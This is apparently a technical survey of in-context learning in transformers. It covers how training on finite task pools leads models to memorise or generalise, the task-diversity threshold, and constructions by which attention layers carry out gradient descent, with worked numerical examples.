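Counting exact repeats, however, misses functions that are merely similar. Take the rule "bits 2 and 7 are 1 and bit 6 is 0". A model that had stored only "bits 2 and 7 are 1" would still give the right answer on seven of eight random inputs. Bhattamishra and colleagues also rely on the size of the class when they test existing language models. They consider it virtually guaranteed that a model learns functions from such a large combinatorial space using the context examples alone. For discrete classes, a better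 check would be to find the stored function that agrees with the test function on the most inputs and compare its accuracy with the model's.

### Training on limited data

Researchers can also test for memorisation by deliberately making it easier. Garg and colleagues did this in two series of experiments, keeping the length of training the same. In the first, they drew every batch from a fixed set of complete prompts. With 100,000 prompts, each one appeared about 320 times, and the model still achieved some in-context learning on new functions. With 1 million prompts, its error was close to that of the model trained on 32 million.

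In the second series, they drew the weight vectors from a fixed set but drew new inputs for every prompt. Training on 1,000 functions was enough for some in-context learning, and with 10,000 the error was again close to that of the unrestricted model.

The run with 10,000 functions is in one respect better evidence than the main experiment, because the transformer had ample room to store every function and saw each one in about 3,200 different prompts. Ten thousand weight vectors contain only 200,000 numbers. If the model had answered new prompts with the closest stored function, its error would have been at least 0.505. Its actual error was far lower, so it must have been able to handle functions unlike those in its training set. It may still have stored the training functions and used them whenever they fitted. To find out, researchers have to compare its predictions on old and new functions.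 They can locate the task-diversity threshold by varying the size of the task pool.

Von Oswald and colleagues ran a similar test on a single linear self-attention layer with 10-dimensional inputs. They trained it repeatedly on one fixed batch of 128, 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tasks, each a complete prompt. They then compared its predictions with those of one step of gradient descent, including on inputs larger than those used in training. The predictions didn't agree when the batch had very few tasks. They agreed closely only with about 2,048 tasks or more, which von Oswald and colleagues still consider a very small number.

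We can learn little from this result about memorisation in larger models. As Turnbull and Simon point out, models with linear attention cannot represent the pool-based Bayesian estimator, so this layer could not have recalled its training functions that way however long it trained. It did poorly with 128 tasks probably because training fitted its weights to accidental features of a small sample.

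Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a full transformer block, which adds a feed-forward network to the attention layer, on 8,192 fixed tasks. With a carefully tuned learning rate and batch size, its error on new tasks increased drastically, then suddenly dropped almost to the level of gradient descent. They compare this to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. If they had stopped training early, they could have concluded that the block could only memorise. By contrast, the kernel method in Turnbull and Simon's study does well on new functions before it memorises. A single test at the end of training can therefore mislead in either direction, so researchers should measure the error on new functions throughout training.

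### A checklist of leaks

Most leaks are ordinary programming mistakes or shortcuts, and many of them show up as a gap between the error on training prompts and the error on prompts with newly drawn functions. New inputs alone aren't enough, because a model that had memorised the training functions would still pass the test. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) handles this correctly. It trains on a finite task pool with new inputs in every batch, but draws the functions for validation and testing from the full distribution.

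*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between test and training error as a fraction of the training error. In the paper's model, a value of 5 roughly separated memorisation from generalisation. With few distinct prompts, the training error was close to zero while the test error rose during training. The value of 5 comes from one simplified model, so it is a rough guide at best.

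The other measurement is the training error at each number of context examples. In the standard linear task, the normalised error on new functions can't average less than 1 with no examples or less than 0.5 with 10. If the error on training prompts is clearly lower, the model must be using stored prompts or functions. A model that has stored whole prompts can identify one from its first input, so its error is below 1 even with no examples. A model that has stored functions needs at least one output to identify the right one, but without noise, one or two examples are in principle enough to do this among 10,000 stored vectors, so its error falls far too early.

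| Leak | How it happens | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reused seeds in training | Parallel processes start from the same random seed, or a restarted run begins again from the first one | The same weight vectors recur in a log of the generated functions |
| Reused seeds in testing | The test program uses the training seed and so regenerates training prompts | The test error rises when the seed changes |
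| Precomputed data | The program stores a set of prompts to save time and trains on it repeatedly | The error is lower on stored prompts than on new ones, and too low even without examples |
| Test functions from the task pool | The test prompts have new inputs but old functions | The test error rises when the functions come from the full distribution |
| Low dimension | A few numbers define each function, as with sparse weights | The nearest stored function has about as low an error as the model |
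| Small or uneven class | There are few possible functions, or the generator favours some of them | Test functions turn up in a count of the training functions |

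## Finding how many training tasks are enough

When every prompt has a new function, a model has little to gain from storing old ones, but its success doesn't show how many functions the training needed. To find out, researchers train separate models on fixed pools of functions of different sizes. A model trained on a pool of one function could store it and ignore the context examples. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested pools of up to about a million functions to find the size at which the model stops relying on stored functions.

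### Two ideal predictors

The functions are linear in 8 dimensions, with weight vectors drawn from N(0, I). Each prompt has 16 examples, and each output contains Gaussian noise with variance 0.25. For a pool of size M, the program draws M weight vectors once. Every training prompt then uses one of them, chosen at random, with new inputs and new noise. The main model has 8 layers of width 128 and trains for 500,000 steps on batches of 256, or 128 million prompts in total. No prompt repeats, but with a pool of 1,024 functions, each function appears in about 125,000 prompts.

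The best possible predictor for someone who knows the pool is the pool-based Bayesian estimator. It estimates the weight vector as a weighted average of the stored ones:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−Eⱼ/2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the sum of stored vector wᵢ's squared errors on the context examples, and σ² is the noise variance. With no examples, all the shares pᵢ are equal and ŵ is the average of the pool. Each example then lowers the shares of the vectors that fit it badly.

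Someone who knows only that weight vectors come from N(0, I) should use ridge regression instead, with the noise variance σ² as its penalty.

A one-dimensional example shows the difference between the pool-based estimate and ridge regression. The pool contains only the weights +1 and −1, and a test prompt uses a new function with weight 0.5. The prompt has one context example, with input 1 and output 0.5. The stored weight +1 predicts an output of 1, so its squared error is 0.25 and its likelihood is proportional to exp(−0.25/0.5), or about 0.61. The weight −1 predicts −1, so its squared error is 2.25 and its likelihood is proportional to exp(−2.25/0.5), or about 0.011. Normalising these values gives shares of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the pool-based estimate is 0.98 − 0.02 ≈ 0.96. Ridge regression gives 0.5/(1 + 0.25) = 0.4.

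More examples make the gap clearer. After ten copies of the same example, the pool-based estimate is practically 1, while ridge regression gives 5/10.25, or about 0.49. The pool-based estimator puts more and more weight on a wrong answer because the right one isn't in its pool.

If the true weight is in the pool, the pool-based estimator is more accurate than ridge regression. With a true weight of 1 and the example 1 → 1, the pool-based estimate is 0.999 and the ridge estimate is 0.8. All training prompts come from the pool, so the pool-based estimator has the lowest possible training loss, and a model that behaves like ridge regression has a higher loss.

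Raventós and colleagues tested each trained model on the pool functions with new inputs and on newly drawn functions. Models trained on up to about 64 functions had errors close to those of the pool-based estimator, so they did very well on the pool functions and badly on new ones. Models trained on larger pools did worse than the estimator on the pool functions but much better on new ones. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) functions, the model predicted new functions about as well as ridge regression, while the pool-based estimator was still clearly worse.

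They also tested functions between two pool functions. They moved from one weight vector to the other, keeping the length at the average of the two vectors' lengths, because a plain average of two random vectors is shorter than either and so makes an easier task. With 32 functions in the pool, the model did as badly at the midpoint as the pool-based estimator. With 1,024, it did better than that estimator but worse than ridge regression. With 32,768, it matched ridge regression even at the midpoint.

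### The task-diversity threshold

A model's error changes gradually as the pool of training tasks grows, so a single series of training runs doesn't show a clear boundary. Raventós and colleagues found one by giving the models more data from the same pools, raising the batch size from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024 without changing the number of steps. They measured the average squared difference between the models' predictions and those of each ideal predictor.

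For pools of 2¹⁰ to 2¹⁴ functions, training on more data from the same pool made the model better at recognising those functions, and its predictions moved away from ridge regression. For pools of 2¹⁵ or more, additional data moved the predictions closer to ridge regression, on new functions and even on those in the pool. The task-diversity threshold is the pool size at which the direction changes, here between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Doubling the number of training steps instead of the batch size gave the same threshold.

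Each function still appears often at this point, in about 3,900 prompts with a pool of 2¹⁵ and the smallest batch size. More training can make the model's general method for linear regression more accurate, or it can help the model tell the stored functions apart. The reversal suggests that the model mainly gets better at telling the functions apart below the threshold, and mainly improves its general method above it. Raventós and colleagues suspect that some form of implicit regularisation, a preference for certain solutions that comes from the architecture or the optimiser rather than the loss, limits how well the model learns to tell the functions apart.

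Raventós and colleagues tested whether the models with large pools had failed to memorise only because they hadn't trained for long enough. They trained a smaller model, with 4 layers of width 64, for up to 2 million steps on batches of 512. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² functions, and it stayed there when they trained four times as long. With small pools, the model first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. This turning point came at a step number proportional to M^0.47, where M is the pool size, so a pool four times as large roughly doubled the time. Just above 2¹⁰ functions, the model kept approaching ridge regression until training ended, although this formula predicted a turning point within the 2 million steps.

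This is good evidence against the simple explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The runs were finite, and the learning rate fell towards the end of each one, which makes late changes less likely.

The model might also store the pool imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues blurred the pool-based estimator by replacing each stored vector with a small Gaussian cloud, whose width they chose to minimise error on new functions. The transformer still did better. They also compared the weights of models trained on large pools with those of a model trained on unlimited functions. Training loss didn't rise much along the straight line between the two sets of weights, but it did when the pool had fewer than 2¹³ functions.

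| Change to the experiment | Effect on the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 16 or 32 dimensions instead of 8 | Rises from roughly 2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ |
| Smaller model | Falls to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² |
| Wider or deeper version of the smaller model | Rises |
| Wider version of the main model | Stays the same |
| More weight decay (a penalty on large transformer weights) | Falls, but the predictions get worse |

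A storage limit seems to explain part of the effect of model size. The main model's layers contain about 1.6 million weights, or about six for every number needed to specify a pool of 2¹⁵ functions. The smaller model has about 200,000 weights, which gives the same ratio for a pool of 2¹². But storage is probably not the only factor, because widening the main model did not raise its threshold.

In the experiments with more dimensions, Raventós and colleagues gave each prompt twice as many examples as dimensions and increased the noise in proportion to the outputs. The threshold then grew roughly in proportion to the dimension. The number of stored functions needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension, so coverage at the threshold gets much worse. By the formula for the nearest stored vector, the nearest of 2¹⁴ stored functions in 8 dimensions matches a new function with a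 normalised error of about 0.14. In 32 dimensions, the nearest of 2¹⁶ has an error of about 0.6. Good coverage of the full distribution therefore does not explain why the models started to generalise.

A model trained on fewer functions than the threshold can do well on new functions for a long time before it moves towards the pool-based estimator. This may explain why, in the limited-data runs by Garg and colleagues, a model handled new functions in 20 dimensions after training on only 10,000, although the threshold there should be about 40,000 if it grows in proportion to the dimension. They measured the error on new functions after a fixed amount of training and didn't test whether more training would have moved the model away from least squares.

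Their data also had no noise, so least squares is exact once there are 20 examples, and memorising the training functions gives no advantage after that. The two experiments differ in model size and prompt length too, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold. A researcher with a new set-up has to measure the threshold again, with at least two amounts of training for each pool size.

### Why models generalise when memorising has a lower loss

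A model trained on a finite pool of functions can learn ridge regression, even though training lowers the loss on those functions and the pool-based estimator has the lowest loss on them. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The pool-based estimator fits the training data better, but it needs a list of all the functions in the pool, while ridge regression needs only a short formula. If training favours simple solutions at first and then gives increasing weight to fit, a model will learn ridge regression first and the pool-based estimator later.

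They turn this into a prediction for any pool size M and number of training steps T. The model's output is an average of the two ideal predictors, and the weights in this average are the probabilities P_mem for the pool-based one and P_gen for the general one, with

log(P_mem / P_gen) = γ · T^(1−α) · ΔL(M) − ΔC(M).

ΔL is the difference between the two predictors' losses on the training data, ΔC is the additional complexity of the pool-based predictor, and γ and α are constants. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression programs and raising the size of the smallest file to a power β. A larger pool increases ΔC because the list of tasks is longer, and reduces ΔL because the two predictors become more alike.

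The model switches from generalising to memorising when the two terms are equal, after

T* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

steps. If α were 0.5, for example, a fourfold increase in ΔC/ΔL would make the switch come 16 times later. When ΔL is close to zero, the switch may be so late that nobody ever observes it.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three constants, α, β and γ, to the outputs of transformers from 11 training runs. On linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the models' predictions, averaged over different model widths, prompt lengths and dimensions. This is strong evidence that a mixture of the two predictors describes what the models do, but weaker evidence for why they do it, because the preference for simplicity is an assumption and the size of a compressed file may be a poor measure of what is simple for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues call this a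 crucial limitation. They did find that models with wider feed-forward networks memorised more and had a smaller fitted penalty on complexity.

Their results also led them to dispute Raventós and colleagues' claim about large pools. In one of their tasks, the model is given a series of coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. Even with many urns in the pool, the models moved slowly towards the memorising predictor as training went on. If the same holds for linear regression, the task-diversity threshold is only the pool size at which this movement becomes too slow to notice.

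The disagreement may be partly about measurement. Raventós and colleagues measured the model's distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues compared its distance to ridge regression with its distance to the pool-based estimator. With a large pool, these two predictors are similar, and a model that is still improving can approach both at once. Both groups could therefore be right, because the model could get closer to ridge regression while getting even closer to the pool-based estimator.

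### Models that researchers can solve exactly

Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit their constants to trained transformers. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the amounts of data from the task itself. They use the urn task in the form of simple documents. Each topic is a list of word probabilities, and each document consists of random words from one topic. A model can learn the training topics, work out which one a document belongs to and use its probabilities. Or it can use a rule that works for any topic:

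probability of a word = (times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + size of the vocabulary).

With a vocabulary of 32 words, a word that makes up 3 of the first 8 gets a probability of 4/40, or 0.1.

This general rule is one of a family of linear maps from word counts to probabilities. For a vocabulary of K words, such a map has K² numbers, so the amount of text a model needs to estimate it doesn't depend on the number of topics. To memorise D topics, the model has to estimate about D·K probabilities, so the training text must contain more than about D·K words. In one experiment, with a vocabulary of 32 words and 512 topics, this is about 16,000 words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. Adding topics therefore delays memorisation without delaying the general rule. With enough topics, the model learns the rule before it memorises the topics, and the period in which it uses the rule grows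 in proportion to the number of topics.

One-layer transformers followed both predictions closely, without fitted constants. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that a model must eventually give up the general rule as the training text grows, unless something limits its weights or its training. They also object to calling the later stage "memorising", since the model has stored the topics rather than the documents. In regression terms, this is function memorisation without prompt memorisation. A model in this state does better on new prompts from functions it saw in training, which is also a kind of generalisation.

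Turnbull and Simon give a different reason why the general solution comes first. Their kernel regression generalises before it memorises, although it compares prompts by a fixed formula and so cannot learn new features (useful quantities to compute from the input). They explain this by splitting the pool-based estimator into polynomial terms. The kernels they study learn the terms with few factors first, and the most important of these is

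Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query).

This sum also works for new functions, and the only properties of the pool that affect it are the average of the weight vectors and their spread in each direction. Longer terms depend on finer details of the pool, such as whether it is lopsided, and pull the prediction towards stored functions. In this account, a model that generalises has learned only the first part of the memorising solution.

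If that is right, the number of functions matters less than how they are arranged. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four functions, each defined by a weight vector in three dimensions. They chose vectors whose average is zero and whose spread is the same in every direction, which puts them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They trained a network with fixed random features on these four functions alone, with 96 context examples per prompt. After a billion training prompts, it predicted new functions almost perfectly and showed no memorisation, although the theory predicts that it would eventually memorise.

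They then ran a similar test on 12-layer transformers, using Raventós and colleagues' noisy 8-dimensional task. Each pool had 256 functions, far below the threshold, with an average of zero and the same spread. The pools differed mainly in kurtosis, a measure of how far their tails differ from a Gaussian's. A model trained on an ordinary random pool first approached ridge regression and then memorised. A model trained on a pool with 30% of the original kurtosis generalised for longer, and one trained on a pool with none generalised until the end of training. Raventós and colleagues' threshold therefore applies to pools drawn at random, and a small, carefully designed pool can do as well as a much larger one.

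But kernel regression is only a rough model of the transformer. With L context examples in d dimensions, the short sum above recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true weight vector on average. With 16 examples in 8 dimensions, that is 64%, and the fraction approaches 1 slowly as prompts get longer. Trained transformers come closer to ridge regression than this sum does, so they must learn more than this one term.

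*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* gives a formula for the weights of a single linear attention layer throughout training. In 10 dimensions, the layer memorised when it had 10 training prompts and generalised when it had 100. Each prompt had its own function, so this experiment cannot distinguish memorising prompts from memorising functions. The layer also has 110 weights that affect its prediction, far more than 10 prompts can determine, so its failure with 10 prompts is ordinary overfitting rather than a smaller version of the task-diversity threshold.

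The balance between old and new functions also depends on the architecture. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, study functions that apply a fixed nonlinear curve to a weighted sum of the inputs. They compare two one-layer attention models. One passes the inputs through fixed nonlinear features before attention, while the other learns a nonlinear curve to apply after attention. The model that learned the curve usually needed fewer training prompts. The model with fixed features needed much longer prompts to pick up the more complicated parts of the curve, but it could reach a lower error on the pool functions when the pool was small and training data was plentiful. Gu and colleagues derived most of these results with a statistical physics method that isn't fully rigorous, but the predictions closely matched their numerical experiments.

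### Separate mechanisms for memorising and generalising

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found two different mechanisms inside a trained transformer, whereas Turnbull and Simon treat memorisation as a continuation of generalisation. The task uses Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has 10 states and a table of 100 transition probabilities. The researchers draw a pool of these tables once, generate each training sequence from one table in the pool, and train a two-layer transformer to predict the next state.

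The general solution is to find earlier occurrences of the current state and count what came next. The transformer does this with a circuit called an induction head, which researchers first identified in language models. The first attention layer copies each state to the position after it. The second layer attends to positions that received a copy of the current state and reads the states there. For example, if the sequence contains "3, 7" twice and "3, 5" once, the model predicts that 7 is twice as likely as 5 after the next 3.

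To memorise, the model has to recognise the chain and recall its table. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector, and the second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain. A feed-forward network then combines this vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. Gibson and colleagues checked this by taking the averaged vector from a sequence of one chain and inserting it while the model processed a sequence of another. The model then predicted according to the first chain's table.

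There were two thresholds. Below about 94 training chains, the model memorised without ever developing the induction head. Between 94 and about 7,000, it developed the induction head first, predicted new chains well for a while, and later switched to memorising. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect it to keep generalising however long it trains. They didn't observe this directly, because the training loss kept falling slowly in all runs. They inferred it from how long the model generalised before memorisation began to lower its training loss. This time grew ever faster with the number of training chains, and the curve they fitted to it becomes infinite at about 7,000.

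The lower threshold depends on whether the model forms an induction head faster than it memorises the chains. The induction head takes about the same time to form for any large pool, while memorisation takes longer when there are more chains. Whichever mechanism gets ahead reduces the error that the other could learn from, so a small lead can decide which one the model ends up using. With 94 chains, some of 64 runs developed the induction head quickly and others never did, although only the random seed differed. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down the learning of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the feed-forward network the identity of the chain, which makes memorising easier, the threshold rose tenfold.

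The upper threshold seems to come from limited capacity. In a reduced version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the final feed-forward network lowered the threshold tenfold. Adding a layer to the first network, which encodes the pairs, made almost no difference. So recovering the right probabilities for each chain limits the model more than recognising thousands of chains does.

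A model can also memorise part of its pool. Gibson and colleagues estimated the fraction of chains that a model would have memorised by the end of training. In pools of more than about 256 chains, this fraction fell steadily as the pool grew, and the trend extrapolates to zero at about 5,000 chains, not far from the other estimate of 7,000. A model trained on a pool of intermediate size can therefore recall some functions while it works out others from the prompt. The average error over the pool would hide this, so researchers should also look at the error for each function.

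Cagnetta and Christensen's argument that models eventually memorise their training tasks applies to a model that has enough capacity and trains for long enough. If a transformer's capacity is too limited to store a large pool of tasks, ridge regression or an induction head can remain its best option. It is still unclear whether limited capacity explains the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found, since widening their main model did not change it.

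Finding the averaging circuit in a model doesn't prove that the model memorised its training tasks. Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to average over the whole sequence, which kept the induction head from forming. With a large enough pool of training tasks, the model still learned to predict new chains. To do this, the averaged vector needs about 100 dimensions, enough to hold all the transition probabilities.

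### Tasks that can be solved either way

With a task pool, a model has to read its context whether it is finding the right stored function or estimating a new one. The choice is plainer in some image tasks, where the model can either recall the query's label from training or copy the label of a similar image in the prompt.

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) used such a task in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They found that in-context learning emerged when the training data contained many classes that each occurred rarely, and when prompts were "bursty", with several examples of the same class close together. Natural text has both properties, since most words are rare and a name that occurs once in an article is likely to occur again soon.

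Increasing the number of classes has much the same effect as enlarging the task pool, because the model has to store more labels. Burstiness instead determines how often the prompt contains the answer, and so how much a model can gain from using the prompt.

An image task in Lee and colleagues' suite repeats the burstiness part of this experiment with handwritten characters from 1,623 classes. Its bursty prompts contain three examples of the query's class. The other prompts contain randomly selected images, which rarely help, so the model has to rely on labels it has memorised. For the test, they held out two classes and randomly labelled one 0 and the other 1 in each prompt, so that memorised labels would not help the model classify these images.

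All of Lee and colleagues' models reached nearly perfect training accuracy, so it couldn't show which method a model had learned. When none of the training prompts were bursty, no model learned from its context. When half of them were, the transformer with the Llama 2 design relied strongly on in-context learning, but the one with the GPT-2 design did not. With 90% bursty prompts, the GPT-2 design consistently learned from its context too. Lee and colleagues suggest that the two designs differ because they encode positions differently. Some other architectures mostly memorised even when all the prompts were bursty and the answer could always be found in the context.

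The bursty prompts thus made in-context learning possible but not necessary. In linear regression with new functions, a model can't do well without the examples in its context, so training keeps pushing it to use them. In the image task, a model that has learned all the labels has almost no training error left, so nothing pushes it to learn from the context as well.

The choice of how many training tasks to use isn't final either. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a model can learn to handle new tasks in context and then lose this ability as training continues.

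Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced the effect in a similar classification task, as well as in linear regression and the urn task. In their classification task, each prompt contains noisy copies of labelled items, and the query is one of these items without its label. A model can copy the label from the prompt or use one memorised in training. With pools of intermediate size, the transformers first copied labels and later used memorised ones. Copying works for any item, but a model that has memorised the items in the pool can also use them to correct for the noise, which lowers its training loss further.

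## How an attention layer can carry out gradient descent

Von Oswald and colleagues showed that one attention layer without softmax can perform exactly the same calculation as one step of gradient descent.

### One step in one layer

Starting from w = 0, with N examples and step size η, the first step of gradient descent gives w = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ, because all the products w·xᵢ in its formula are zero. The prediction for the query is then

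w·x_query = (η/N) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query).

Each example contributes its output, multiplied by a measure of how similar its input is to the query.

Attention without softmax also computes a weighted sum of vectors, with the scores (Qh_query)·(Khᵢ) weighting the vectors Vhᵢ. The two sums are the same if K picks out each example's input, Q picks out the query's input and V picks out each example's output.

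With each pair written as (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the query as (x_query, 0), von Oswald and colleagues use the following matrices (a semicolon separates rows of blocks):

K = Q = [ I, 0 ; 0, 0 ] and V = [ 0, 0 ; 0, −1 ].

The matrices K and Q keep the input and set the output to zero, while V sets the input to zero and flips the sign of the output. The layer multiplies the attention-weighted sum of the values by η/N and adds the result to the vector already at that position. This changes the query's last entry from 0 to minus the prediction, so the model multiplies it by −1 at the end to recover the prediction.

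Other matrices work equally well, because only the products of K with Q and of V with the factor η/N affect the result. Doubling V and halving K leaves the predictions unchanged. V can also contain a nonzero starting weight vector, which would help if the weight vectors in training had a nonzero average.

The factor η/N is fixed in the transformer's weights, so a prompt with twice as many examples would roughly double the step. Later theoretical papers avoid this by having the layer divide by the number of examples.

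### Further steps without storing w

A second step of gradient descent starts from the w that the first step produced, but the layer hasn't written this w down anywhere. Von Oswald and colleagues get around this by changing the targets instead of the weights. If a step changes w by Δw, the new error on example i is

(w + Δw)·xᵢ − yᵢ = w·xᵢ − (yᵢ − Δw·xᵢ).

Subtracting Δw·xᵢ from the target has the same effect on the error as adding Δw to the weights. The layer does this at every position at once. Each target entry then holds the part of the original target that the model doesn't yet predict, and a second layer with the same matrices can take the next step from there.

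Suppose that the hidden function has the weights w = (2, −1). The prompt contains the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 1, and the query is (0, 1), so the correct answer is −1. With η = 1, the entries change as follows:

| After layer | Output entry of the first example | Output entry of the second example | Last entry of the query | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
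| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.375 | 0.125 | −0.125 |

In the first layer, the query's scores with the two example inputs are 0 and 1, so the prediction is ½(2·0 + 1·1) = 0.5. The layers must not count the query itself as an example. Its last entry is zero at first, so including it does no harm in the first layer, but in later layers it would distort the sums.

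Least squares gives the exact answer for this prompt, which is −1. Gradient descent predicts −0.125 after three steps and about −0.81 after ten, and it needs 14 steps to get within 0.1 of the exact answer.

Gradient descent is slow here because the two inputs overlap. The second example has a positive output, so the first step raises both weights. This moves the second weight from 0 to 0.5, although its true value is −1, and later steps have to correct this. The matrix (1/N)XᵀX = [1, 0.5 ; 0.5, 0.5] determines how quickly they do so. Its eigenvalues are 1.31 and 0.19, so with η = 1 each step multiplies the error by −0.31 in one direction and by 0.81 in the other.

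A larger step would shrink the error faster in the slow direction, but with η above about 1.5 the error in the other direction would grow at every step. Even the best fixed step size, 1.33, leaves 75% of the error after each step. If the examples had been (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → −1, whose inputs don't overlap, a single step with η = 2 would have found w exactly.

Preconditioned gradient descent deals with this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix A before taking the step. If A is the inverse of (1/N)XᵀX, here [2, −2 ; −2, 4], the first step goes to (2, −1) instead of (1.5, 0.5), and the prediction is exactly right. An attention layer needs no extra components to include such a matrix, because the product of K and Q can turn the score xᵢ·x_query into xᵢ·(A x_query). But this A is part of the trained weights and is the same for every prompt, so it can correct for correlations that all prompts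 share but not for two inputs that happen to overlap in one prompt.

### Separate tokens and nonlinear functions

For prompts in which inputs and outputs alternate, von Oswald and colleagues proved that one extra attention layer, with or without softmax, can first join each pair into one vector. Each position has a code for its place in the sequence. Q turns the code of position j into the code of position j + 1, and K leaves the codes unchanged, so only the next position gets a high score. The layer then copies the content of position j + 1 over the code of position j, which is no longer needed.

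With softmax, this copying only works if the scores are large. Among 20 positions, if the next position scores 1 and the rest score 0, it gets only 13% of the attention, while a score of 10 gives it 99.9%. Each output position also fetches the next example's input, which creates false pairs that a second attention head has to erase. In a GPT-style model, information only moves forwards, so each input has to be copied to the position of its output.

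Nonlinear functions need a feed-forward network before the attention layer. Suppose that this network turns an input x into the features m(x) = (x, x²). The function y = 3x − 2x² is not linear in x, but it is linear in the features, with the weights (3, −2). The attention layer can then take the same gradient step on m(x), and its prediction is

(η/N) Σ yᵢ (m(xᵢ)·m(x_query)).

Stacking such blocks gives a form of kernel regression, in which the product m(xᵢ)·m(x_query) measures how similar two inputs are.

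The context examples determine only how the model combines the features. The features come from training, so they are knowledge of the task family. A model with the features x and x² can fit any new parabola through the origin, but it would fit a sine wave badly no matter how many examples the prompt contained. When Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model on sine waves, its feed-forward network learned features suited to them.

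### Constructions that process one example at a time

Akyürek and colleagues gave two other constructions that keep w in the hidden vectors and use ordinary transformer layers with softmax and feed-forward networks. They first showed that a single layer can copy numbers from an earlier position, multiply or divide numbers, or apply a linear map. They then wrote learning algorithms as sequences of these operations.

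Multiplication is the least obvious of the four operations, since a feed-forward network only adds its inputs and passes the sums through a fixed curve. If that curve is GeLU, a common choice, then GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b) is close to 0.8ab for small a and b. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, dividing this by 0.8 gives about 0.0194, compared with the true product of 0.02. A model can make the result more accurate by scaling its numbers down first.

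Their gradient descent uses one example per step and includes the penalty λ from ridge regression:

w′ = w − 2α (x (w·x − y) + λw),

where α is the step size. The layers copy x to the position of its output, compute w·x, subtract y, multiply the difference by x, add the penalty and update w. They then copy the new w to the next position and multiply it by the next input. This takes nine operations, and so at most nine layers. The hidden vectors need O(d) numbers, meaning that their length grows in proportion to the dimension d.

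The other construction computes the ridge regression solution directly. Its main difficulty is inverting the matrix XᵀX + λI, which a transformer has no simple way to do in one go. Akyürek and colleagues use the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse A⁻¹ when one more example arrives:

new inverse = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹x xᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x).

It starts from I/λ and needs only multiplication, subtraction and one division by a single number. In the two-input example with λ = 0.01, it gives a prediction of −0.96 after one update per input, while two steps of gradient descent gave 0. It needs a larger hidden vector, of O(d²) numbers, to hold a d × d matrix. As published, the construction uses about 3d² + 5d numbers. For d = 8 that is about 230, which fits into the 512 numbers per position in the same paper's trained model. For d = 20 it is about 1,300, more than the 256 in the model that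 Garg and colleagues trained.

Both constructions need a constant number of layers per example, so a single pass over n examples takes O(n) layers. The 40 pairs in their prompts would require a few hundred layers, but their trained model had 16. It therefore can't be running either construction literally, one example after another. Von Oswald and colleagues' layer uses all the examples at once, so it needs only one layer per gradient descent step, however long the prompt is.

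### From possible weights to trained weights

All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Akyürek and colleagues describe their layer counts as enough to implement each algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) states the assumptions behind a version of the one-step construction and warns against taking it as an explanation of in-context learning in practice. For example, real transformers use softmax, which violates one of these assumptions.

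In 2023, three groups working independently proved that for a single layer of linear attention, the best weights do correspond to a step of gradient descent. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, assumed inputs and weight vectors from N(0, I), Gaussian noise in the outputs and a new weight vector for every prompt. Under these conditions, every setting of the layer's weights with the lowest possible expected loss makes the prediction

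η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ·x_query),

with one particular value of η.

Mahankali and colleagues' proof starts from the best possible predictor, which is ridge regression. The layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector it effectively uses and the ridge solution. The layer can't reach the ridge solution, since that would require a matrix inverse. They then show that replacing the ridge solution with η Σ yᵢxᵢ changes the loss only by a constant, so the layer minimises its loss by matching this sum, which it can do exactly.

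Two symmetries make the replacement possible. Flipping the signs of w and the noise flips the sign of every output but leaves the prompt equally likely, so many terms in the loss average to zero. Rotating all the inputs also leaves their distribution unchanged, so no direction is special and only the overall step size remains to be chosen.

Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best single layer of linear attention still takes a gradient step on a linear model for many nonlinear target functions, such as random neural networks with Gaussian weights in the first and last layers. A linear attention layer cannot use the nonlinear structure. If a trained layer's predictions match gradient descent, the match may therefore reflect what the architecture can compute as much as what the task requires.

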